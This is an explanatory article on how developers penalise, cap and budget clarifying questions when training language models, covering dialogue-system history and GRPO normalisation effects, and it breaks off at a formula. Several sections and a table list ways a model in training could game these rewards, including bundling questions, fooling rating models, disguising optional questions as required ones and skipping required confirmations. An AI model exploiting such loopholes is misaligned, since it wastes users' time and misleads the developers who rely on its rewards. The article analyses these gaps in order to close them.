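# Charging language models for clarifying questions: penalties, caps and question budgets in training

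## Why training puts a price on questions

A language model asks a clarifying question to learn what a user's request means before it acts or answers. Developers can teach a model to ask such questions by running it through many simulated conversations and rewarding the ones that end well. Because each question takes some of the user's time, developers usually include a penalty for asking in the reward, limit the number of questions during training, or do both. The model may pester users if the penalty is too low, or never ask if it is too high.

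*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses requests about company accounts from a benchmark called Pacific. One request is "In which year was Transition costs and project assets less than 100 million?" Only the model can see the accounts. The table lists that item twice, under "other current assets" and under "other assets", and the answer is a different year for each.

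Suppose the model guesses that the user means the line under "other assets" and answers 2018. The user meant the other line, for which the answer is 2020, but has no reason to doubt the reply because the model didn't mention that there was a choice. If the model instead asks which category the user has in mind, the user says other current assets, and the model gives the correct year, 2020, after one more exchange.

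Asking doesn't guarantee a correct answer, though. Before training, Berant and colleagues' model also responded to this request with a question, asking its simulated user what "less than 100 million" meant. The user said it meant under 100 million, and the model, having used a turn on the question, still gave the wrong year, 2018.

### Learning from simulated conversations

Training on conversations requires a great many of them. Berant and colleagues ran 192 conversations on each of 3,744 Pacific requests, or about 700,000 in a single round. That is too many to hold with real people, so a second language model, the user simulator, plays the user.

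Each ambiguous request comes with a list of possible meanings. The training program picks one meaning at random and gives it to the simulator, which sends the model only the ambiguous wording. The model can give one answer, give several answers for different meanings, or ask a question. If it asks, the simulator replies based on the assigned meaning. After the model answers, the simulator extracts whatever fits that meaning, and the program scores the extracted text by how many words it shares with a reference answer.

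The simulator may answer only the question it is asked, without revealing the full meaning of the request. Otherwise the pointless question about 100 million would have scored as high as the good one about categories, and the model would learn to ask questions but not which ones to ask. The simulator also may not answer the original request from its own knowledge, because then the model's answer would not affect the score. As a check, Berant and colleagues discarded conversations in which more than half the words in the simulator's final answer did not appear in the model's reply.

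After the conversations are scored, training updates the model's weights to make the behaviour in high-scoring conversations more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network to predict the score, makes choices that lead to better scores than predicted more likely, and limits how much the model can change in one step. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) doesn't use a second network. It runs several conversations from the same request and compares each score with the group's average. A penalty that applies equally to every conversation in the group therefore cancels out, so the penalty for asking questions affects what the model learns only when some attempts asked more than others.

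Self-training on the best conversations is simpler. The developers sample many conversations, train the model to imitate the highest-scoring ones, and repeat. Berant and colleagues ran three rounds of this, but they had to avoid rewarding lucky guesses. When a request has two equally likely meanings, about half of blind guesses are right, and a lucky guess scores higher than a careful question because it avoids the penalty for asking. Training on only the single best conversation for each request would therefore teach the model to guess. To prevent this, Berant and colleagues averaged the scores of all the conversations that followed the same sequence of moves, picked the sequence with the best average, and then selected the best examples of it.

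### Why the whole conversation has to count

Developers usually fine-tune chat models on people's judgements of single replies, and people tend to judge clarifying questions unfavourably. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues) and *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) both argue that training on one reply at a time gives a model little reason to ask. Annotators rarely see what a question leads to, and they may find an attempted answer more helpful than a question even when the answer is wrong or long-winded.

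The evidence is consistent with this account. Herlihy and colleagues had a language model classify 600 English requests from a public set of chat logs. It classified more than 23% as severely under-specified, meaning they were hard to answer well without information the user had left out. GPT-4 still favored direct answers to such requests by a wide margin. Other features of GPT-4's training could also have produced that habit, so the finding doesn't prove the account.

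Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, and training scores only the next reply, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess scores 0.5 on average, while a clarifying question scores 0 because it contains no answer. If training instead scores the whole conversation, which researchers call a dialogue-level reward, the guess still averages 0.5, but the question gets the same score as the final answer. That score is 1 if the user's reply makes the meaning clear and the model then answers correctly.

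Real gains from asking are smaller. On the ambiguous Pacific requests, Berant and colleagues' untrained model scored 52 out of 100 when it had to answer immediately and 63 when it had to ask one question first. On the clear requests, the forced question lowered the score from 72 to 69.

The task score doesn't count the user's time. A conversation that reaches the right year after one question scores the same as one that takes six, so training updates don't favour the shorter one, and any question with some small chance of helping is worth asking. Herlihy and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to know whether an outfit suits an event. A sensible chatbot asks what the user is wearing and what the dress code is. Another might also ask about height, trousers and favourite colour. They observe that unlimited questions might pin down the user's intent best, but the result is "completely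 irrational for the user to engage with". A person would eventually give up, but a simulator keeps answering unless someone programs it to stop.

The usual remedy is to subtract something for each question:

R = S − α × n

Here S is the task score, n is the number of clarifying questions in the conversation, and α is the question penalty. With scores out of 100 and α at 20, the highest value in Berant and colleagues' training, a correct answer after one question earns 80. A blind guess between two meanings averages 50, so the model does better to ask. If it is already 90% sure of the meaning, answering at once averages about 90, which is better than asking. In general, the model should ask when the gain from asking, δ, is larger than α. Berant and colleagues also subtract a small amount for each word of the final answer. Without that, a model could avoid the question penalty by answering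 every meaning it can think of.

### Penalty, hard cap and average budget

A question penalty discourages questions without limiting their number. A model can still ask five questions if each one improves the expected result by more than the penalty. The developer sets the size of the penalty, α, but only finds out afterwards how many questions the model asks, which is a problem for anyone who needs to promise users a maximum.

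A hard cap guarantees the user that the model will ask no more than a set number of questions in each conversation before it answers. Questions within the cap carry no penalty, however, so a cap of one does not by itself stop a model from asking one question every time. Berant and colleagues used both a cap and a penalty. They allowed a single question, because their requests typically had only one point of ambiguity, and penalized the model for asking it.

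An average question budget limits the mean number of questions across conversations. If seven of ten requests are clear and the other three need three questions each, a model that asks only those nine questions averages 0.9 per conversation, which is within an average budget of one. A hard cap of one question per conversation would leave each of the three unclear requests two questions short, while still allowing a needless question in each of the other seven. However, an average budget doesn't limit how many questions any one user gets, so a single user could get all of them.

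Papers use the word "budget" for both of these limits, which causes confusion when comparing results. Readers can tell which limit a paper means by checking whether any single conversation may exceed the number.

### The per-turn charge in spoken dialogue systems

Engineers penalised dialogue systems for each turn long before language models could hold a conversation. The telephone systems of the late 1990s had to collect details such as the departure city one by one, and often misheard them. *Recent research advances in Reinforcement Learning in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Frampton and Lemon, 2009) credits Levin and Pieraccini with first proposing, in 1997, that such a system learn its strategy by reinforcement learning. *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert, 2000) developed the idea, treating dialogue design as an optimisation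 problem. Its objective for air travel was a weighted sum of the number of turns, the number of records fetched from the database, a penalty for presenting too many flights at once, and whether the task succeeded.

The penalty on turns did not remove every wasted question. Frampton and Lemon point out that the learned strategy kept collecting origin, destination and airline even when earlier answers had left one matching flight or none. The strategy did not take into account the number of matches after each answer, so it could not detect when the next question was useless.

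Deciding how much weight to give success and each cost was harder. In *PARADISE*, a framework for evaluating dialogue systems, Walker, Litman and colleagues discuss an earlier comparison of two train-timetable systems. One explicitly checked each item with the user and needed 23 utterances to find a train from Turin to Milan, while the other included its checks in the next question and needed 10. The slower system succeeded more often, but the researchers who compared the two had no way to tell which difference mattered more. Walker and colleagues proposed estimating the weights with a linear regression of users' satisfaction ratings on success and each cost.

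Walker later applied the method to a system for reading email over the telephone, using 219 dialogues from 73 users. According to Frampton and Lemon, the measures available to the regression included elapsed time and number of turns. The regression retained task completion and three measures of how well the speech channel was working, but no measure of length. These four measures explained 39% of the variation in user satisfaction. Poor speech recognition also makes dialogues longer, so users may well have minded the length, and the study covered only one system. But the result gives no direct support to the per-turn penalty that became standard.

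Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, describe a small penalty per turn plus a large bonus for success as the typical approach. They used it themselves, for a telephone system that recommended restaurants in Cambridge. Each dialogue earned

20 × (1 if successful, 0 if not) − number of turns

so that a success in six turns earns 14, a failure in six turns earns −6, and each extra turn costs a twentieth of a success. Their dialogues had a maximum of 30 turns, and near that length the formula behaves oddly: a success on turn 25 earns −5, which is less than giving up after two turns. Successful dialogues averaged fewer than ten turns, so this probably mattered little in practice.

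*A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) used the same reward, with a maximum of 25 turns, in its public set of 18 simulated tasks. *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators* (2021) kept a small penalty per turn while training the dialogue system and the user simulator together with a shared reward. In all these systems the penalty applies to every turn, including the one that gives the caller the restaurant's phone number.

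Some researchers did not penalize each turn. Singh and colleagues' NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey, received a reward of +1 for a completed task and −1 otherwise, and task completion rose from 52% in training to 64% in testing. NJFun learned only when to confirm an item and when to let the user lead, so it had limited room to ask many questions. In 2002, Pietquin and Renals penalized the system for continuing and also used a simulated user who could hang up, and who grew more likely to do so each time the system asked again for the same item. They set those probabilities by intuition. Similarly, Frampton and Lemon write that researchers chose the reward weights in most of this early work "in a fairly ad hoc manner".

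## Choosing what to charge for: questions, turns, words or effort

In the formula R = S − α × n, the developer must decide what n counts. Engineers of telephone systems could count turns, because each turn held one short exchange. A language model can put five questions in one message, or write two pages before it asks anything, so the number of turns is a poor measure of how much work the user did. If the penalty leaves out some kind of user effort, the model can raise its score by requiring more of that effort and less of the kind that is counted.

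If a user types "recommend a laptop" without giving a budget or purpose, an assistant can ask about both in one message, or ask about the budget first and the purpose after the user replies. Both approaches use two questions, but the first takes one turn and the second takes two. A charge per turn therefore penalizes the second approach twice as much as the first, while a charge per question penalizes them equally.

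### Turns

The simplest charge is a fixed amount for every exchange before the answer:

R = S − α × (number of turns)

This captures waiting and interruption, and the training program can compute it without reading the messages.

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) use the laptop request as an example and charge for turns in this way. They remove known pieces of information from complete requests and score a conversation by how well the final answer covers the full set, minus a fixed amount per turn. Each question also earns a bonus for every missing piece it brings out, up to a ceiling. The simulated user reveals every missing piece that a message asks about, so the charge and the bonus together favour compound questions. A message that asks about both budget and purpose uses one turn instead of two and can earn two bonuses, so it scores higher than either single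 question when training compares them.

The training reward in *When and What to Ask* (2026) creates a similar incentive. At each turn before the last, a message that targets at least one missing item earns 0.8, and a message that targets all of them earns 1.0. A message that targets none loses 0.8, and answering too early loses 2.

Bundling two easy questions in one message is probably less trouble for the user than sending them some minutes apart. But a long list of questions can be a burden, and in some settings even two are too many. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists the penalties added while training a counselling model. One applies to any reply with two or more distinct questions, on the grounds that they cause "conversational overload". Another applies to replies that offer a list of activities to choose from, which can burden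 the person just as much without containing a second question.

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, ran eight language models as customer-service and shopping agents and limited how many messages each could use to ask the user questions. Without a limit, the models bundled more than one question into 52.5% of those messages. With a limit of one message, they did so in 64.1%.

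Bundling had little effect on the total. The average message went from 1.9 questions to 2.1, and the number of separate questions per session fell from 5.4 to 1.7, almost as steeply as the number of messages. But these models only read about the limit in their instructions. A model trained under a charge per turn gets a higher score each time it bundles questions, so it could bundle much more.

### Separate questions

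Counting the separate questions inside each message closes this gap:

R = S − α × (number of separate questions)

Rajput and Vogelstein (2026) count this way for that reason in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*. The two laptop questions now carry the same penalty whether the model sends them in one message or two. A developer who thinks that each interruption also burdens the user can penalize both questions and messages, for example by deducting 4 points per question and 2 per message from a task score out of 100. The total penalty for the two questions is then 10 points in one message and 12 in two.

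During training, a language model usually counts the questions, and it must decide whether "Which size and colour?" is one question or two. The model being trained can also request more information with fewer questions. "What do you need from this laptop?" counts as one question, but a proper answer covers budget, purpose, weight and battery life and may take the user several minutes. "I'll assume a budget of $1,000 unless you tell me otherwise" contains no question, but the user still has to check it.

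### Words and tokens

A charge for length comes closer to the time that people spend reading and typing. Developers measure length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Wu and colleagues trained COLLABLLM on a reward for the whole conversation with three parts:

R = S − min(λ × tokens, 1) + J

The token count covers what the user reads and writes. J is a score between 0 and 1 that a second language model gives for qualities such as interactivity. The rate λ is 0.0001 for writing documents and 0.0005 for code and mathematics, so the penalty for 100 extra tokens is 0.01 on a document and 0.05 on a program, compared with a perfect task score of 1.

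The penalty cannot exceed 1, so it stops growing at 10,000 tokens for documents and at 2,000 tokens for code and mathematics. Wu and colleagues chose the lower rate for documents because document lengths vary widely and the penalty would easily reach its maximum at a higher rate.

The ceiling matters in mathematics too. Before training, the model wrote an average of 3,400 tokens per mathematics conversation. Cutting 1,000 tokens from a conversation of that length would not change the penalty, which stops rising at 2,000 tokens. The best trained version still averaged about 2,400. One likely explanation is that training scored each reply on the conversation so far plus a short simulated continuation, and many of these partial conversations would have been under 2,000 tokens.

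A token charge can encourage questions. On a coding task, a 500-token program built on a wrong assumption incurs a penalty of 0.25, while a 30-token question and a 20-token reply together incur 0.025. A question that prevents one discarded draft therefore avoids ten times the penalty it adds. J also rewards questions, since Wu and colleagues' interactivity rubric gives its top grade to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions".

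The trained model asked more questions, including when it had no need to. Wu and colleagues gave the code-trained version a set of questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training. It answered 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. The test can't separate the effect of the token charge from that of J, but the charge didn't prevent needless questions.

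A model charged by the token can shorten its questions by leaving out whatever makes them easy to answer. "Discrete GPU?" uses fewer tokens than "Will you play games or edit video on it?", but a buyer who doesn't know what a GPU is has to look it up or guess. A charge that counts only the assistant's tokens also ignores the length of the user's reply, and the single word "Requirements?" can make the user type a paragraph. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark for clarifying questions, has a token-based cost that mainly reflects the assistant's side. It adds a separate penalty for interactions that are redundant, incomplete or unsupported. A question counts as unsupported if it sounds natural but wouldn't help distinguish between the possible meanings of the request.

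### A weighted mix of turns and tokens

Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, combine turns, the user's tokens and the assistant's tokens in one measure of effort. They train an assistant to predict how the user would respond to a draft and to revise the draft before showing it. The drafts that the user never sees cost nothing. The effort cost of a conversation is

C = 0.5 × (turns ÷ maximum turns) + 0.1 × (user tokens ÷ user maximum) + 0.4 × (assistant tokens ÷ assistant maximum)

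Each token ratio is capped at 1, so C lies between 0 and 1. For writing tasks, the maxima are 6 turns, 2,000 user tokens and 900 assistant tokens. A 30-token question with a 20-token reply adds about 0.098 to C: 0.083 for the turn, 0.013 for the question and 0.001 for the reply.

The reward gives this cost a weight of 0.01, against a weight of 1 for the task score:

R = S − 0.01 × C

A conversation with every term at its maximum therefore loses one hundredth of a full task score. The question above lowers the reward by about 0.001, so it is worth asking if it raises the result by more than a tenth of a point out of 100. In mathematics, where the task score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, even the longest correct conversation scores 0.99, more than any wrong one. The charge can therefore only affect rankings among correct conversations and among wrong ones. It has slightly more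 influence in writing, where the task score measures word overlap with a reference document and two drafts can differ by less than 0.01.

A charge this small can still have a large effect on training. Zeng and colleagues use a version of GRPO that takes the difference between each attempt's reward and the group average, then divides it by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose all four attempts at a mathematics problem are correct, but three have an effort cost of 0.2 and one has 0.6. The rewards are 0.998 for the three short attempts and 0.994 for the long one, which become +0.5 and −1.5 after the division. The results would be the same if the fourth attempt were wrong and there were no effort charge, making the rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0.

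So when task scores tie, training discourages a long correct conversation as strongly as it would discourage a wrong one in an otherwise correct group. Raising the weight from 0.01 to 1 would make almost no difference to that group, because the division sets how strongly effort counts in a tie. The weight does determine whether effort can override the task score when scores differ. Scores also tie when all four attempts fail, and training then favours the shortest failure, which could teach the model to give up early on hard requests.

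Zeng and colleagues also trained the assistant without the effort charge, and the comparison suggests that the charge made conversations shorter. On writing, every conversation without the charge ran to the limit of six turns, while conversations with it averaged 4.9 turns and scored about the same (19.1 against 19.2 out of 100). On coding, the charge reduced turns from 4.0 to 3.6 and the score from 54.4 to 51.1. On mathematics, the number of turns hardly changed, but the assistant's visible text fell from 871 tokens to 541 and the score from 82.2 to 79.6. The drops in score may be noise, since they are not much larger than their standard errors and come from single training runs.

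On writing tasks, a token that the user types adds about a ninth as much to the charge as a token that the assistant writes, and on coding about a thirteenth. Most people type more slowly than they read, so it seems that user tokens should count for more than assistant tokens. With these weights, a model could lower its charge by asking short questions that call for long answers. That didn't happen here. On writing tasks, users typed 87 tokens per conversation with the charge and 113 without it. But the simulated users gave short answers, so the model had little to gain from such questions.

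Another loophole is that the charge for assistant tokens stops growing at 900 tokens. Zeng and colleagues compare the length of the whole conversation with a maximum meant for one turn. The trained assistant averaged 960 visible tokens on writing, so another draft often added only the charge for the turn.

### Reading effort and avoidable questions

All these measures charge as much for a pointless question as for a useful one of the same length. One remedy is to score the questions themselves. *Asking What Matters* (2026) does this in training a model to ask about software problems. Its reward includes the term

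1 − (redundant questions ÷ total questions)

where a question is redundant if the problem report already answers it. Similar terms cover questions that resemble each other and questions that a typical user couldn't answer. Because the terms are shares, they put no price on the number of questions. One redundant question out of two scores 0.5, but one out of ten scores 0.9, so a model can raise this term by adding eight acceptable questions around the bad one. A developer who uses shares like these also needs a charge or a limit on the total.

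The user-attention cost that Zhang and colleagues propose in *Ask Less, Ask Better* keeps the count and adds two surcharges. They use it to evaluate agents and did not train a model on it, but the formula would fit into a training reward. For each message that asks the user something, the charge is

1 + (1 − r ÷ 20) + (1 − v ÷ 10)

and the cost of a conversation is the sum over all such messages. A language model supplies both ratings. Readability, r, runs from 0 to 20 and reflects whether the message is short, clear about what it needs, and limited to one thing that the user can answer without decoding jargon. Question value, v, runs from 0 to 10. It is high only if the conversation doesn't already contain the answer, the agent's tools can't retrieve it, the task needs it, and the user can supply it. The rating model sees the conversation up to the question but neither the reply nor the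 outcome, so a sensible question doesn't become expensive because the user happened to give an unhelpful answer.

Suppose a customer wants to exchange an item in each of two conversations, and the agent asks one question in each. The first agent asks the customer to confirm which order they mean, although the account holds only one. This question might score 16 out of 20 for readability because it is easy to read, but only 2 out of 10 for value because the agent could have looked up the answer. The charge is 1 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 units. The second agent finds that the size is out of stock and asks whether a different model would do, which only the customer can decide. If this question scores 16 for readability and 8 for value, the charge is 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. A plain count of questions would charge 1 unit for each conversation.

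Zhang and colleagues checked the cost against people's judgements. Two professional annotators read 60 pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions and chose the more tiring one in each pair, without knowing the scores. Excluding ties, they picked the conversation with the higher cost 75% of the time (95% interval about 65% to 85%). In another 60 pairs, where the number of questions differed, the annotators nearly always said that the conversation with more questions had the more burdensome questions, but they found it more tiring overall in only 62.5% of answers. The number of questions alone is therefore a weak guide to how tiring a conversation is.

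Almost all of the agreement at equal counts came from question value. Ranking the pairs by value alone matched the annotators 73.6% of the time, compared with 57.3% for readability alone and 56.7% for the number of words in the questions. Neither of the latter two was clearly better than chance. This is tentative evidence against token charges, because the researchers had selected pairs of similar length. The pairs also differed little in readability, so the study had little power to detect an effect of readability.

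The study has other limits. The annotators read transcripts of simulated conversations and answered no questions themselves. The conversations came from only two models, and each equal-count pair differed by at least half a unit, which left out the close cases. A training reward depends on the size of each charge, but the annotators only ranked the conversations. Their rankings can't show that a question charged at 2.0 units is 43% more burdensome than one charged at 1.4, and the researchers had set both surcharge weights to 1 beforehand.

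The choice of rating model also matters. In a separate test on pairs of single questions, the model that Zhang and colleagues used agreed with annotators about question value 90% of the time, slightly more often than the annotators agreed with each other. A model from another company, given the same instructions, agreed 77% of the time. The ratings could be less reliable in training than in evaluation, because the trained model could learn phrasings that the rating model scores highly but users don't like.

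Because the formula charges per message, it again favors bundling questions, an advantage that counting separate questions had removed. Two messages, each rated 16 for readability and 8 for value, incur a total charge of 2.8 units. If combining them lowers readability to 12, the charge falls to 1.6. Even at a readability of zero, it would be only 2.2. Charging one unit for each separate question, plus the surcharges, would remove most of that advantage.

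Any charge falls only on the questions an agent asks, so it has to work alongside a task score that drops when the agent fails to ask. Zhang and colleagues tested an agent that checked each proposed question against a memory of the user's earlier answers. On a shopping task, its questions got higher value ratings, but it learned 22.6% of the shopper's unstated requirements, against 28.3% without the check. About half of that difference remained when the two agents asked equally often. The agent with the check had mistaken options listed on product pages for things the shopper wanted.

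### Confirmations that policy requires

Many agents must ask the user certain questions whatever the request. A company may require its agent to verify a customer's identity before opening an account, or to get a clear yes before issuing a refund. Zhang and colleagues exempt these required questions from both the limit and the attention cost.

The case for exempting required confirmations from the charge is stronger in training than in evaluation. Suppose three of four attempts ask the customer to confirm a refund and the fourth does not. Unless the task score detects this breach of policy, the fourth attempt would score highest because it avoids the charge, and the model would learn to skip required confirmations.

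Exempt messages still take up the user's time. Without a limit, the eight models averaged 2.8 charged messages and 3.4 exempt ones per session. In telephone support, GPT-6 Astra sent about 1.6 charged messages and nearly 12 exempt ones. Because a conversation can be long even when its attention cost is low, developers should report exempt messages separately.

The exemption also gives a model a reason to present an optional question as required. Zhang and colleagues use a language model to read the policy and label each request, and they apply the full charge to any message that adds an optional question to a required one. On 100 test cases, the labels agreed with human annotators 91% of the time, about as often as two annotators agreed. Every disagreement affected whether a message was charged, so a model in training could find and repeat wording that gets the wrong label.

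### Units, loopholes and remedies

| What the charge counts | How a model can lower it without sparing the user | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Put several questions in one message | Count separate questions, with a smaller charge per message if interruptions matter |
| Separate questions | Ask one broad question that needs a long answer, or state an assumption for the user to check | Count the user's tokens as well, and treat requests to check an assumption as questions |
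| Assistant tokens | Ask terse or technical questions, or make the user do the typing | Rate readability and count the user's tokens |
| Weighted mix of turns and tokens | Shift work to the cheapest term, or keep writing after a term reaches its ceiling | Set the weights by how long people take to read and type, and set ceilings above normal conversation lengths |
| Share of redundant or unanswerable questions | Add acceptable questions to dilute the bad ones | Charge for the total number too |
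| User-attention cost | Bundle questions, or learn wording that the rating model favours | Charge for each separate question, and check the ratings against people during training |
| Any of these, with required confirmations exempt | Present an optional question as a required confirmation | Label requests from the written policy, charge for mixed messages and audit the labels |

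## Setting the size of the penalty

Once a developer has decided what to count, they still have to choose α in R = S − α × n. A sensible starting point is how much questions improve the result, which the developer can measure. However, the training algorithm GRPO rescales rewards in a way that can cancel the chosen penalty.

### The break-even rule

A question raises the expected task score by δ and lowers the reward by α. The model therefore earns more by asking when

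δ > α

Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0. On some request the model succeeds 55% of the time if it answers at once, 80% of the time after one question and 84% of the time after two. One question gains 0.25, and another gains only 0.04 more. The expected rewards at three penalties are:

| α | Answer at once | Ask one question | Ask two questions | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
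| 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.24 | No questions |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.64 | One |
| 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Two |

For this request, answering immediately is best when α is above 0.25, asking one question is best when α is between 0.04 and 0.25, and asking two is best when α is below 0.04. Raising α from 0.05 to 0.20 lowers the reward but doesn't change the best choice.

The rule is this simple only when each question adds less to the chance of success than the one before. Take a request to book a flight that gives neither the date nor the destination. The model might succeed 5% of the time with no questions, 10% after learning one detail and 90% after learning both. At α = 0.2, the first question adds only 0.05, less than its penalty, so a model that judged each question by its immediate gain would answer too early. But both questions together add 0.85, for a total penalty of 0.4. A reward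 for the whole conversation handles this case correctly because it credits the first question with everything that follows.

### The useful range

When a request is clear, the gain from asking a question (δ) is close to zero because the model can already infer what the user means. In principle, any positive penalty (α) is then enough to discourage needless questions. For ambiguous requests that the developer wants the model to ask about, α must stay below δ, or asking will reduce the model's reward.

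A developer can estimate both ends of the range for the penalty before training by running the same requests twice, once forcing an immediate answer and once forcing a question. Berant and colleagues ran a version of this test on Pacific and found that forcing a question gained 0.11 on ambiguous requests and lost 0.03 on clear ones. A penalty (α) of 0.05 falls between these two values.

However, an average gain of 0.11 can come from very different requests. A question might gain 0.4 on some requests, while on many others the untrained model asks something useless and gains nothing. A penalty of 0.2 would then still leave the best questions worth asking. The average gain also changes during training, rising as the model learns to ask better questions and falling as it gets better at answering without them. The developer should therefore recheck any estimate from the untrained model later in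 training.

There may be no suitable α if the training set mixes tasks with very different stakes. Suppose a question raises the chance of a good result from 92% to 99%, both when the user wants a film recommendation and when the user wants to send money. With success scored as 1 and failure as 0, δ is 0.07 for both. At α = 0.1 the model never asks, which is fine for films but leaves an 8% chance of paying the wrong person. At α = 0.05 it always asks, which cuts that risk to 1% but bothers the user who only wants a film.

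One solution is to make the task score reflect the stakes. If a wrong payment scores −9 instead of 0, the gap between right and wrong is 10 and the same question raises the expected score by 0.7, so at α = 0.1 the model asks about payments but not about films. *Value of Information* (2026) uses this idea in a decision rule. For each candidate question, an agent computes the expected utility of acting after the answer, then subtracts the utility of acting now and a fixed penalty per question. It asks the question with the highest positive result, or acts if none is positive. Another solution is to vary the penalty and tell the model its value, as Berant and colleagues do with their steerable policies.

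### How GRPO distorts the price

The break-even rule assumes that training responds to rewards in proportion to their size. Standard GRPO doesn't. For each conversation it computes an advantage, the number that sets how strongly training encourages or discourages what the model did. *DLER* (2025), which concerns penalties for long answers, gives the usual formula:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

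The following results are derived from this formula, not from training runs. If eight conversations from one request all succeed and four of them contain a question, the four without a question earn 1 and the four with one earn 1 − α. The mean is 1 − α/2, and every reward differs from it by α/2, so the standard deviation is also α/2. Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives +1 for each conversation without a question and −1 for each conversation with one.

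When task scores tie, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty, as happens with Zeng and colleagues' effort weight of 0.01. Training then discourages the question equally whether α is 0.01 or 0.5. In groups of only two conversations, the division always removes the size of the difference between the two rewards and keeps only its sign, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out.

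A mixed group from an ambiguous request might contain four conversations that ask and succeed, two that guess correctly and two that guess wrongly. With α at 0.1, the mean reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.41.

| Conversations | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four that ask and succeed | 0.9 | +0.2 | +0.49 |
| Two that guess correctly | 1.0 | +0.3 | +0.74 |
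| Two that guess wrongly | 0.0 | −0.7 | −1.72 |

A lucky guess earns 1.5 times as much credit as a question. Training on this group still favours asking on balance, because the wrong guesses pull the average for the four guesses down to −0.49. If α rises to 0.5, the advantage of asking falls to zero, which is the correct break-even point for a guess that is right half the time. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't move the break-even point when the guesses in a group succeed at their true rate.

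The problem arises in groups where the guesses are all correct or all wrong, and these may be common. This happens when the training program assigns the same hidden meaning to all eight conversations and the model always guesses the most likely meaning. Suppose the guess is correct for 60% of requests, a question always reveals the hidden meaning, and the model asks in half of each group's conversations. At α = 0.1, asking earns 0.9 on average and guessing earns 0.6, so the model should ask. But asking gets an advantage of −1 in the 60% of groups where the guess is correct and +1 in the other 40%. Its average advantage is therefore −0.2, and training moves the model towards guessing.

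In this simplified setting, α has no influence as long as it is between 0 and 1, and the model learns to ask only if its guesses are wrong more often than right. Without the division, asking gets −0.05 in the 60% of groups where the guess is right and +0.45 in the 40% where it is wrong, for an average of +0.15. The average stays positive until α reaches 0.4, the limit given by the break-even rule.

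### Remedies for the distortion

The simplest repair is to leave out the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that uses only the reward minus the group mean. In the group of eight successes, the advantages then become ±0.005 at α = 0.01 and ±0.25 at α = 0.5, so a penalty fifty times as large has fifty times the effect. To keep the advantages in a convenient range, a developer can divide all of them in a training batch by the same number, which preserves their relative sizes.

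The repair also changes how much weight training gives to easy and hard requests. For rewards that are either right or wrong, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that Dr. GRPO raises the average success rate, while standard GRPO gives extra weight to requests that the model nearly always or almost never gets right. With standard GRPO and large groups, an improvement at a success rate of 95% counts about 2.3 times as much as the same improvement at 50%.

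Even without the division, the lucky guess stays ahead in the mixed group, at +0.3 against +0.2, because its reward is higher. Sampling more conversations per request helps, as does drawing the hidden meaning afresh for each conversation, so that lucky and unlucky guesses appear in the same group. In self-training, Berant and colleagues average over conversations with the same sequence of moves for the same purpose.

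Subtracting the mean has a further consequence that no choice of divisor removes. Since the advantages in a group add up to zero, some successful conversations can get negative ones when nearly all succeed. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes the problem for long answers: if 15 of 16 attempts are correct, correct answers of above-average length may inevitably end up below zero. For a question penalty the condition follows from the formula. A successful conversation keeps a positive advantage only if

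α × (its questions − the group's average number) < the group's failure rate

If 15 of the 16 conversations in a group succeed and half of the 16 include one question, a successful conversation that asks has a negative advantage once α exceeds 0.125. This is the right result when the request is clear, but when it is ambiguous, it penalizes a sensible question because the guesses in that group happened to be correct. Some developers offset this with a bonus for questions on requests labelled ambiguous.

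*DRPO* (2025) changes how the advantage is calculated so that a correct answer never gets a negative one. In its example, a length penalty under GRPO lowers a long correct answer's advantage from 1 to −0.17, while DRPO gives such an answer a smaller but still positive signal. Applied to clarifying questions, this method would avoid discouraging a useful one when other attempts in its group happened to succeed without asking. It would also weaken the pressure against needless questions, because a successful conversation that included one would still get a positive signal.

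*GDPO* (2026) proposes another fix, which could make the problem worse for a question penalty. It normalises each part of the reward separately, adds the parts together and rescales the sum across the batch, to stop different combinations of rewards from collapsing into the same advantage. But if the penalty is one of those parts, dividing it by its own standard deviation removes α from every group, including the mixed ones.

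In the mixed group above, the task score would contribute +0.58 to each success, and the penalty would contribute −1 to each conversation with a question and +1 to each without. Asking would score −0.42 before the batch rescaling, although it earns 0.9 on average and guessing only 0.5. A developer who uses this method has to multiply the penalty part by a small weight after normalising it. In this group, the weight would have to be below 0.58 for asking to score above zero, and it can no longer be read directly as a share of a success.

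### Subtracting a cost or shrinking the reward

Some developers multiply the reward by a factor that falls as the conversation goes on, instead of subtracting a fixed amount. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, use a reward of this kind:

r = 1 ÷ log₂(t + 1)

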